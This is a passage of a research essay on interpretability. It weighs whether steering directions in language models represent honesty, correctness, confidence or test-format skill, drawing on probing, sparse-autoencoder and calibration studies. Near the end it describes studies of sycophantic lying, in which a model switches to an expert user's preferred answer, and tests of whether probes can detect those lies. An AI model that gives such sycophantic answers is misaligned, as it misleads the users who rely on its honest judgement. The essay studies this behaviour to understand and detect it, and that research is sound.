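The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the direction mainly carries one of four things: honesty, correctness, confidence or skill at the test format. Each has a prior probability of 0.25. The chance of seeing the gain is 0.2 if the direction carries honesty, 0.6 if it carries correctness, and 0.5 if it carries either confidence or format skill. Seeing the gain therefore lowers the probability of honesty from 0.25 to 0.11 (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, out of a total of 0.45). Suppose the same direction then succeeds on a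 separate test of honesty, where the chance of success is 0.8 for honesty, 0.2 for correctness, 0.2 for confidence and 0.1 for format skill.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of the gain | After the gain | Chance of passing the honesty test | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Correctness | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Confidence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
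| Format | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The gain more than halved the probability that the direction represents honesty, but passing one good honesty test still made honesty the most likely explanation. This holds only if the test distinguishes honesty from the other explanations. If a correctness direction also had a 0.8 chance of passing, the probability would be 0.20 for honesty and 0.61 for correctness. TruthfulQA has this problem as an honesty test, because a direction towards correct answers should also do well on it.

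The chances assigned to the gain are also debatable. Off-target improvements are common, so 0.2 may be too low a chance of a gain if the direction represents honesty. With 0.35 instead, the probability that it represents honesty would fall only to 0.18. The 0.5 for confidence is probably too high, because making a model surer of its first choice doesn't change its MMLU score.

Even a direction that represents correctness won't necessarily produce a capability gain. Armstrong and colleagues compared correctness directions from ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five models. In three of the models, every pair of directions was nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.16, and no pair in any model went much above 0.3. A correctness direction taken from TruthfulQA might therefore do little to improve MMLU scores.

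The example also assumes that only one of the four explanations is true and that, given that explanation, the two results are independent. Real directions may represent several properties at once.

### A mixed direction, or a pure one whose effects spread?

Suppose steering for honesty raises a model's exam score by changing something other than honesty. The vector may be a mixture, v = h + c, where h is an honesty component and c is another component, such as correctness, that came in with the examples. Or the vector may be pure, v = h, and later layers may respond to it by changing other properties. For instance, a model that has learned that honest authors tend to be careful might produce more careful answers when steered towards honesty. The gain would then be a consequence of honesty in that model, and the direction would still represent honesty, so the premise that side effects reveal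 what a direction represents would be false.

If the direction is a mixture, researchers could in principle remove the component c and lose the gain while keeping the effect on honesty, whereas a pure direction would have no separate component to remove at the layer where they add the vector.

Side effects of steering are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models and scored their responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, while random directions had almost no effect. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

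The effect of steering one trait on another often differed from the reverse effect. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict these differences.

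Mixtures can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that the side effects arise in later layers. Suppose features a and b are at right angles and of equal length. The steering vectors a + 0.5b and b − 0.5a have a cosine of zero, yet the first also raises b and the second also lowers a. Ong and colleagues have better evidence that side effects spread through later layers. Using only unsteered text, they estimated how a push travels to later layers, and correctly predicted the sign of 68–78% of the major side effects they flagged. This shows that later layers matter, but the push they traced could itself have been a mixture.

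Behaviour alone also cannot show what a vector contains. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) note that a small push αv changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where J is a matrix describing how the output responds to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some other vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the output can distinguish them.

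They also compared two truthfulness vectors, one computed as a difference of means and the other as the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity between them was −0.32 in a Qwen model and 0.08 in a Llama model, but their measured effects on truthfulness were nearly the same. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that both did very little would also give similar results, and truthfulness was measured with a general text classifier that doesn't check facts.

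J depends on the prompt, so a component of a vector that has no effect on answers in an honesty test might still change answers on an exam. Two vectors can therefore score the same on the honesty test and have different effects on MMLU. We can learn something from the gain about how a vector acts on exam questions, but not which label to give the vector.

### Does the absence of a gain show that a direction is pure?

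A direction can leave a model's MMLU score unchanged and still represent much more than honesty. Its effects may cancel out, for example if a correctness component fixes four answers in a hundred while the disturbance from steering makes four others wrong. A confidence component could leave the model's first choice on every question unchanged. The steering may also be too weak to change many answers, or the direction may contain something that MMLU doesn't test, such as politeness or a tendency to give long explanations.

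An unchanged score, like HiDRA's, is therefore only weak evidence that the direction is pure. To find out what the direction represents, researchers need to test it in situations where the four explanations predict different results. The table gives the prediction for a direction that represents only one of the four properties, assuming its effects don't spread.

| What the direction carries | Neutral exam | Model has a reason to lie | Model sincerely believes a wrong answer | Same questions in another format |
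|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Score barely changes | Answers match its beliefs more often | It still gives the wrong answer | Score barely changes |
| Correctness | Score rises | Answers become right more often, even when its belief is wrong | It switches to the right answer more often | Gain remains |
| Confidence | Score changes only if a different option comes first | It gives the same lie, with more confidence | It gives the same wrong answer, with more confidence | Confidence rises again, with little effect on the score |
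| Format | Score rises | It lies as often as before | It still believes the wrong answer, but makes fewer format mistakes | Gain shrinks or disappears |

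## Could the direction be raising confidence?

Models tend to be right more often when they are sure, so a direction derived from true and false answers could reflect confidence as well as correctness. Steering along it might make a model surer of its answers without improving them. The effect on an exam score would depend on how the scoring method converts probabilities into marks.

### Sharpening never changes the top answer

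A model gives every candidate token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest way to raise confidence is to multiply all the scores by the same number. Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. Multiplying the scores by three changes the probabilities to 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 and almost 0. This makes the model much more confident in A, which was already its answer. If the correct answer is B, the model is still wrong, and the probability of B has fallen from 0.31 to 0.18.

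Multiplying the scores by a positive number doesn't change their order, so this kind of sharpening can't affect an MMLU score that depends only on the most probable letter. It also can't affect text that a model writes greedily, by taking the most probable token at every step.

Raising confidence can affect accuracy when the model samples its answers at random, because it then picks its most likely answer more often. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, sampled answers from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. They varied the temperature, a number that divides all the model's token scores before sampling. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2, which multiplies every token score by five, raised accuracy from 45.4% to 50.4% without any steering.

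Sharpening can also change the ranking of multi-token answers. Suppose the two tokens of answer X have probabilities 0.4 and 1, those of answer Y have 0.6 and 0.6, and a single rival token has the remaining probability at each step. X is more probable overall, at 0.40 to Y's 0.36. Tripling the scores turns a 0.6 to 0.4 split into 0.77 to 0.23, which makes Y more probable, at 0.60 to X's 0.23. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole answers on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so sharpening could have contributed to ITI's gains there. It could not have produced the gain on MMLU if they scored single letters.

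Raising confidence can explain a gain on MMLU only if it changes the model's top answer on some questions. Steering might do this by strengthening the leading answer partway through the model. Suppose answer A leads B by 2 to 1.5 at an intermediate layer, and later layers add 1 to B's score. Without steering, B wins by 2.5 to 2. If steering first adds 0.8 to whichever answer is ahead, A wins by 2.8 to 2.5. This improves accuracy only if the early leader is right more often than the answer that would have overtaken it.

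A fixed steering vector can't raise confidence directly, because near the output it shifts each answer letter's score by about the same amount on every question. To strengthen A on one question and C on the next, it has to act through later layers that respond differently to the two questions.

### Steering towards confidence without truth labels

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a new vector at every token. Their method, USteer, works as follows at each chosen layer:

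1. Apply the model's output step to the layer's activation, as if it were the last layer, and find the token that currently leads.
2. Compute a confidence score, g(z) = (w·z)² / |z|², where z is the normalised activation and w is the list of output weights for the leading token. The score is high when z points in nearly the same direction as w.
3. Find the direction in which g rises fastest. This is ∇g = (2(w·z)/|z|²) (w − ((w·z)/|z|²) z). The second bracket is the part of w at right angles to z, so a small step turns the activation towards w without making it longer.
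4. Carry this gradient back through the normalisation to the original activation x, and take one step of size α along it.

These steps don't use information about which answers are true. Liu and colleagues used labels only to choose α, which they did separately for each test on a validation set.

On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.2-1B scored 50.94% without steering, 54.46% with ITI and 54.05% with USteer. The two methods differ by only five questions out of 1,221, so at least on this test, a push towards confidence (USteer) can produce about the same gain as a direction taken from true and false answers (ITI). The gains are uncertain because each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. When the model sampled its answers, USteer still led by 2.0 to 3.3 points at all four temperatures, but those runs reused the same questions.

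ITI and USteer could produce similar gains in different ways. Liu and colleagues tested both methods on four reasoning tests with two small models. If ITI worked by raising confidence, the two methods should help most on the same combinations of test and model, but the correlation between their gains across the eight combinations is only about 0.07. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, USteer added 4.8 points to Llama's score and ITI added 0.9. On AQuA, which has algebra problems, ITI added 2.4 points to Qwen-2.5-3B's score and USteer added 0.4. Many of these gains are small enough to be noise, which would also weaken the correlation.

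Comparing answers by confidence gives the confidence account more support. Liu and colleagues grouped Llama's answers by how probable their tokens were without steering, then pooled the results of the four tests. The table shows the net gain in percentage points.

| Questions | USteer | ITI | TruthX | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Least confident 25% | +6.7 | +5.1 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
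| Least confident 5% | +14.4 | +9.8 | +9.8 | +8.5 |

The least confident quarter of the questions produced about three fifths of the total gain from USteer, ITI and TruthX. We would expect this if ITI and TruthX helped by tipping the model between answers it rated almost equally likely. But DoLa shows the same pattern without adding anything to the activations. It is a decoding method that compares the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. Almost any change to a model will flip its least confident answers first, and those answers are probably wrong more often, which leaves more to gain. The least confident 5% is also only about 150 questions, so ITI's gain there is a net 15.

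USteer's results raise doubts about why it works. Its confidence score should help only where it predicts which answers are right. For Llama's last layer, the score's AUC for predicting correct answers was 0.75 on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 0.52 on StrategyQA, which is close to chance. Yet accuracy rose more than twice as much on StrategyQA as on GSM8K. The 4.8-point gain on StrategyQA is 11 more correct answers out of 229, which could be luck.

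Liu and colleagues also tried a version that raises the leading token's ordinary probability, which is closest to what confidence means here. It improved Qwen-2.5-3B's score on CommonsenseQA by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 for standard USteer. On the larger Qwen-3-32B, standard USteer improved scores by at most half a point on each of the four tests.

In all these experiments the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. This gives a push toward confidence more chances to change the result than a test that reads a single letter straight after the question, because an early change in wording can affect the answer. In one example, the question was why a woman who wanted a kitten and a puppy got only the puppy. Without steering, the model reasoned that kennels are where pets live and chose "kennel". With USteer, it reasoned that she had room for only one pet and chose correctly.

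USteer raised Llama's confidence. At a temperature of 1.0, the average probability of the tokens the model sampled rose from 0.675 to 0.719. Liu and colleagues didn't measure this for ITI, so their results don't show whether ITI also made the model more confident.

### Does raising confidence raise accuracy?

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two properties inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They sorted MMLU questions by whether the model was right and whether it was confident. They measured confidence by the entropy of the four answer probabilities:

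H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all four answers are equally likely. Patel and colleagues counted the model as confident on the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy and uncertain on the quarter with the highest, and set the middle half aside.

Patel and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that writes an activation as a sum of a few active features from a dictionary of thousands, each with its own direction. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones, and as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. They called a feature "confounded" if it met both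 conditions.

To see what the features do, they set chosen ones to zero while the model answered. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Group | Features found | Effect of suppressing them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 700 | The most damaging single feature cost 10.2 points of accuracy. Suppressing 63 screened features together lowered entropy by 0.38 and barely changed accuracy. |
| Incorrectness | 255 | The average single feature changed accuracy by −0.03 points and entropy by +0.001. |
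| Confounded | 102 | Suppressing 55 screened features together raised accuracy from 61.91% to 63.01% and lowered entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. |

The result for the 63 uncertainty features fits the argument about sharpening, because the model became much more confident while its accuracy barely changed. Only the 55 confounded features raised accuracy noticeably, by about 77 questions out of 7,021. They also raised Llama's accuracy by 0.8 points on ARC and 0.7 on RACE, a reading comprehension test, so the gain on MMLU is probably not just luck. In Gemma, confounded features added only 0.2 points.

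Patel and colleagues suppressed each candidate feature alone on a separate half of the questions, and kept it only if entropy fell and accuracy did not. This screening favoured features that were safe to remove. When they selected confounded features for lower entropy alone, suppressing the resulting 86 features reduced entropy by 0.60, almost as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points. The two interventions raised confidence by nearly the same amount, yet their accuracies were almost 12 points apart. This gap came from screening for accuracy, which used the answer key.

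As a control, they suppressed random features that had passed the same screening, and accuracy was 61.96%. Screening alone therefore doesn't produce the gain. But suppressing the random features also left entropy almost unchanged at 0.818, so this control doesn't show what an equally large change to the model would do.

The incorrectness features may also appear harmless because they are chance findings, which would have no effect when suppressed. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for this possibility. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, compared with 90% of the confounded ones.

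Confounded features suggest how a truthfulness direction could raise confidence and accuracy together. They are more active on wrong answers, so they should appear with a negative sign in a vector that subtracts the average activation on wrong answers from the average on right ones. Adding that vector would make them less active. Patel and colleagues didn't test steering vectors, and a vector built this way would not have gone through their screening.

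### Can activations reveal confident errors?

If truth directions encoded only confidence, a probe should identify wrong answers no better than the model's output does. Confident answers are the best test of this, because the output gives little indication of which ones are wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran this comparison with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. An answer counted as confident if eight further attempts at the question all matched it. Between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong. Linear probes separated the right answers from the wrong ones with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.77, while the best single measure based on the output reached 0.55 to 0.62. The probes did especially well on calculation errors, where the model had read the right figures but combined them wrongly.

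Some of that success has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. In a pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached 0.625 using only surface features of the text. The probe on Llama's confident answers scored just 0.08 higher. Probes also lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUC when Wang moved them between FinQA and another financial test, which we wouldn't expect of a general direction for correctness.

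The advantage of probes over output confidence also varies widely between tests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared the two on the half of the claims each model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, the median advantage across 15 models was 0.18 AUC for difference-of-means probes and 0.30 for trained linear probes. On film reviews and two reading tests, the medians ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. Models got 39% of their confident TruthfulQA claims wrong but only 17–26% on the other three tests, so those tests had fewer confident mistakes for a probe to detect.

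On TruthfulQA, the difference-of-means advantage was 0.15 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and only 0.03 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Size does not fully explain this difference, because Gemma4-31B and Qwen3-27B are both larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama and had advantages above 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues ran every model without its usual chat format and with reasoning switched off, which may have made some models' direct answers unusually poor.

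Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *The Confidence Manifold*. On TruthfulQA, probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94 in four models, while output-based measures reached 0.44 to 0.64. On three more conventional tests with Qwen2-7B, asking the model whether an answer was true worked about as well as using its activations.

They also steered six models along a correctness direction. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate on TruthfulQA fell from 56% to 52% when they steered towards correctness and rose to 61% when they steered away from it. Random directions changed the error rate by less than a point. Many errors on TruthfulQA are misconceptions that models assert confidently, so steering towards confidence should entrench them. Liu and colleagues warn of the same risk with USteer. The improvement on TruthfulQA is therefore evidence that these directions do more than raise confidence.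 ITI's gains on TruthfulQA support the same conclusion, as do the extra "I have no comment" replies at higher strengths, which don't seem to reflect greater confidence.

However, a probe can beat output confidence without having any extra information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) shows this in six image-recognition models. It replaced the real correctness labels with random ones whose probabilities depended only on the model's confidence, so the internal activations held no information about the labels beyond what the outputs gave. A non-linear probe still showed an improvement from using the activations in 308 of 600 evaluations, while a linear probe showed none. This objection applies less to Wang's results, because those probes were linear and also beat trained combinations of four output measures by 0.11 to 0.16.

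On multiple-choice questions, the closest match to MMLU, activations seem to add less. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, adding them to a baseline of output signals raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Early in a model's reasoning, activations add little across different questions once the baseline includes question difficulty, but they can still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Steering for a better exam score needs information that separates answers to the same question, because the model has to choose between them.

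### Stated confidence is a separate property

A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, about what two unrelated directions would give.

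This doesn't show that confidence and accuracy are unrelated inside the model, because the weights of a trained probe tilt away from other features. When Miao and Ungar used differences of means instead, the cosine depended on the prompt. It reached 0.26 when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, and −0.63 when it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. In the combined task, steering towards higher stated confidence lowered accuracy, and stronger steering lowered it further. So a direction that mainly raised stated confidence would be a poor explanation for a higher exam score.

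The confidence that matters for MMLU is the probability of the chosen letter, which can behave differently from stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the two in Gemma 4 31B, with one steering vector for stated confidence and another for calibrated token probabilities. According to Tran's summary of that work in *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would later give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The calibrated token probabilities did track correctness. The near-right angle between stated confidence and accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the idea that ITI raises token-level confidence.

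Tran's experiments suggest that a correctness probe can also detect a model's commitment to its answer. He trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then asked the model to answer again. Among 80 questions where it repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79. If the probe measured only truth, repeating a wrong answer should not have raised the score. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B after he trimmed its answers, but it did not replicate on new questions in four other models.

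### Calibration checks

Measuring confidence alongside accuracy can show whether a direction is raising the model's confidence. Pure sharpening raises average confidence and leaves accuracy unchanged. It should also have little effect on the AUC with which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since it mostly preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. A direction that gave the model better access to correct answers should raise accuracy, with a smaller rise in confidence on the answers the model still gets wrong.

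The published figures for Patel and colleagues' intervention allow a rough check of Llama's confidence. The probability of the top answer is always at least exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the answer distribution. Llama's average entropy was 0.205, so its average confidence must have been at least 81%, while its accuracy was 63%. The intervention made the model slightly more accurate but left it overconfident by at least 18 percentage points.

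Researchers often summarise such gaps with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighted by the number of answers. This measure can mislead on its own, because raising an underconfident model's confidence reduces the error. A model can also score well by giving every answer a confidence close to its overall accuracy.

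Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found something close to this with stated confidence. On 842 questions its calibration error was 0.037, compared with 0.070 for a measure based on agreement among sampled answers. But agreement was twice as good on resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between the bins:

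resolution = Σ sₖ(aₖ − a)²

Here sₖ is the share of answers in bin k, aₖ is the accuracy in that bin, and a is the overall accuracy. If every bin has the same accuracy, resolution is zero and confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome, rewards both good calibration and good resolution.

Measured confidence also depends on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage, as a verbal label, and as a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. For a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities a model assigns to the options are a safer basis for comparison than a stated percentage.

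Good checks also vary the strength and direction of steering. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), weakening an overconfidence direction improved calibration up to a moderate strength, after which the benefit levelled off or shrank in most settings, so testing a single value of α could be misleading. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports calibration, AUC and accuracy together for Llama-3.3-70B, and compares an ambiguity direction with a sentiment direction and 20 random directions. The ambiguity direction beat most random directions in some settings but not consistently, which would have been easy to miss with fewer controls.

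The most direct check is the rate of confident errors, which is the share of all questions the model answers wrongly with confidence above a threshold fixed in advance. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly before steering and 640 after. Before steering, it gives 300 answers with over 90% confidence and gets 30 of them wrong. After steering, it gives 600 such answers and gets 120 wrong. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but confident errors have quadrupled from 3% of all questions to 12%.

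The error rate among confident answers is also worth reporting, because it can give a different impression from the share of all answers that are confident errors. In Wang's experiment, confident errors made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B and 5% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. Much of that difference arose because only 36% of Llama's answers were confident, compared with 82% of Qwen's. Among confident answers, the error rates were closer, at about 23% for Qwen and 15% for Llama.

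## Does a truth direction follow correctness or the model's own judgement?

Researchers usually build a truth direction from right and wrong answers, which they sort with an answer key. When asked afterwards whether its answer is correct, a model says "yes" more often if the answer is right. The right answers therefore include more that the model endorses, so a difference of means also captures endorsement. The direction could reflect agreement with the key, the model's own endorsement, or both. Separating the two requires right answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses.

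### Right answers that the model rejects

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected conflict cases from four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were either maths problems or questions about which actor played a character in a film. The procedure for each model was:

1. Sample eight answers to every question, keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and pick one of each at random.
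2. Record the activations at the last token of each answer.
3. In a separate step, show the model its answer, ask whether it believes the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
4. Keep the pair only if the model gives at least 70% to one verdict on both answers.

Each answer is then right or wrong according to the key, and endorsed or rejected by the model. Writing μ for the average activation of a group, Lu compares three directions:

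mixed = μ(right, endorsed) − μ(wrong, rejected)

self-judgement = ½[μ(right, endorsed) + μ(wrong, endorsed)] − ½[μ(right, rejected) + μ(wrong, rejected)]

correctness = ½[μ(right, endorsed) + μ(right, rejected)] − ½[μ(wrong, endorsed) + μ(wrong, rejected)]

The mixed direction is the sum of the other two. In the correctness direction, endorsed and rejected answers have equal weight on both sides of the subtraction, so the model's own judgement should cancel out. Lu also built a correctness-only direction, which is the closest match to ITI. It is an ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers, regardless of how the model judged them.

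Lu took each direction from one subject and used it to score conflict cases from the other. A direction that follows correctness should score right answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed, and one that follows the model's own judgement should do the reverse. The table gives the AUCs, averaged over the middle-to-late layers.

| Model | Transfer | Correctness-only direction ranks wrong but endorsed answers higher | Self-judgement direction ranks endorsed answers higher | Correctness direction ranks right answers higher |
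|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
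| OLMo-3-7B | Films to maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight transfers, the correctness-only direction favoured wrong answers that the models endorsed, even though it was built without using the models' verdicts. The mixed direction did the same in 91% of layer-transfer combinations.

Overlap between the two labels doesn't fully explain this. In Lu's samples, the models endorsed right answers 10 to 51 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was smallest for OLMo on maths, yet the direction from those answers produced the strongest reversal, 0.874. The correctness direction, which should be free of the overlap, also scored below 0.5 in every transfer, possibly because endorsement comes in degrees. If a model gives its right answers a 99% chance of being correct and its wrong but endorsed answers 80%, balancing the numbers of endorsed answers still leaves the right ones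 more strongly endorsed.

The correctness direction still carried some information about correctness. When Lu compared answers to the same question across all four groups, right answers scored higher than wrong ones that the model had given the same verdict. But the model's endorsement raised the score two to four times as much as correctness did.

Lu then applied the maths and film directions to MMLU and a two-option version of TruthfulQA without refitting them. Lu inserted each option's letter as the model's reply, rather than letting the model choose, and asked the model for a verdict. Across 16 transfers, the self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. The pattern therefore also holds on the two tests that matter most for interpreting ITI.

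Self-judgement also differs from output confidence, which Patel and colleagues studied through uncertainty features. In the film conflicts, correct answers that the model rejected tended to have higher token probabilities than wrong answers it endorsed, while the reverse was true in the maths conflicts. The self-judgement direction still transferred both ways, and it outperformed the correctness direction in all eight transfers even after Lu adjusted for answer probability and length.

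The sample is highly selective because it contains only questions that a model answers both rightly and wrongly, with firm verdicts on both answers. For OLMo on maths, only 362 of 1,584 pairs passed the last filter. The verdicts also depend on the question's wording. When Lu asked for the letters X or Y instead of "Yes" or "No", the number of wrong MMLU options that OLMo firmly endorsed rose from 128 to 857. The self-judgement direction still did better than the correctness direction in all 16 transfers, though four of the differences were inconclusive. Lu tested no model above 14 billion parameters. Lu also didn't steer with any of the directions, so the results cover only what the directions detect.

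### Is following the model's judgement a sign of honesty?

If a model's verdict on an answer reflects what it believes, then it is honest when it gives a wrong answer it endorses and dishonest when it gives a right answer it rejects. A direction that tracked only honesty should therefore rank these conflict cases as Lu's directions did. On this reading, the results favour the view that truth directions carry honesty rather than correctness.

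However, the rejected answers in Lu's data came from random sampling, which sometimes picks an answer the model considers improbable, so they were probably not lies. The direction may therefore separate likely-looking mistakes from unlikely-looking ones, or familiar answers from unfamiliar ones. Lu notes that the verdicts may reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment as well as a check for correctness.

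Choosing only conflict cases creates another problem. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of whether an answer is right, and says "yes" whenever the estimate is above a threshold. It sees 100 right and 100 wrong answers and judges 80 of each correctly, so the estimate is a good guide to correctness overall. But the 40 conflict cases are the answers the model misjudged. All 20 wrong answers it endorsed score above all 20 right answers it rejected, so the estimate's AUC for correctness on these cases is zero. Lu's results therefore count against a direction that follows the answer key better than the model's own verdict does, but they don't distinguish endorsement from the model's best estimate of correctness.

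Some of that estimate only reflects how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, using either the model's own activations or another model's. On full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage, because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions where only one of two models was right, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's, but they gave no advantage on maths.

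For factual questions, the extra information may be about whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that activations reflect whether a model is relying on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A false answer is therefore hard to detect when it comes from the same recall process as a true one. Such errors would often be the answers in Lu's data that were wrong but that the model endorsed, though neither study tested this.

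### What happens when researchers steer along a judgement direction?

In an earlier paper, *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) steered along a direction for judgement. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and found the direction in which its activations varied most. That direction closely followed the model's support. Scores along it also correlated at 0.995 with scores along a separate direction for true and false statements about alphabetical order.

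Steering along this direction could move the model's answers to factual yes-or-no questions towards or away from the truth, and its reasoning changed to match. When steered towards a wrong answer about alphabetical order, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" as its reason for putting "ice" before "house". In another example, it stressed the differences between toads and frogs when steered towards "no", and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes".

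These results show why a direction can be good for detecting true statements but poor for making a model produce them. An activation that scores high on the direction usually accompanies a true statement, because the model usually accepts true statements. Adding the direction makes the model accept more statements, including false ones. On a balanced test of yes-or-no questions, this should raise accuracy where the correct answer is "yes" and lower it where the correct answer is "no".

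A four-option exam gives the model no statement to accept, so the effect of steering is harder to predict. Steering could help if it led the model to choose options it would endorse on reflection, and if those endorsements were more often correct than its first choices. That would fit the idea that honesty brings out knowledge the model already has. But the endorsements in Lu's MMLU data were often unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B firmly rejected only 13 of the 400 right options, but firmly endorsed 403 of the 1,200 wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B endorsed 75 wrong options and rejected 169 right ones.

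### How general are truth directions?

Other experiments seem to show that truth directions transfer well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple true and false statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on MMLU and TriviaQA. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones on both tests. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the sampled answers were right. The probe accepted about 80% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right.

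This is compatible with Lu's findings. In an ordinary sample, the correct answers and the answers the model endorses are mostly the same, so a probe for either would be a useful filter. Bao and colleagues suggest that their probes capture widely accepted human beliefs as well as truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain truth directions, some more general than others. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five types of statement: facts about the world, definitions, logic, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

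The probes almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, which are false or insincere answers that a model gives to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to MMLU science and maths questions. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who had already chosen an option. If the model switched to the user's choice, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used prompts where the expert preferred the model's original answer. The probes distinguished the lies from the comparison cases with an AUC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

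If these answers were lies, a direction for honesty should have detected them. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so that every switch produced a wrong answer, which a direction for correctness should have detected. The failure is therefore evidence against both readings, at least as general accounts of what the probes follow. The expert's opinion may have persuaded the model, in which case the model would endorse its switched answer, which might even be honest. Ying and colleagues didn't ask the model to judge its answers afterwards, so this is a guess.

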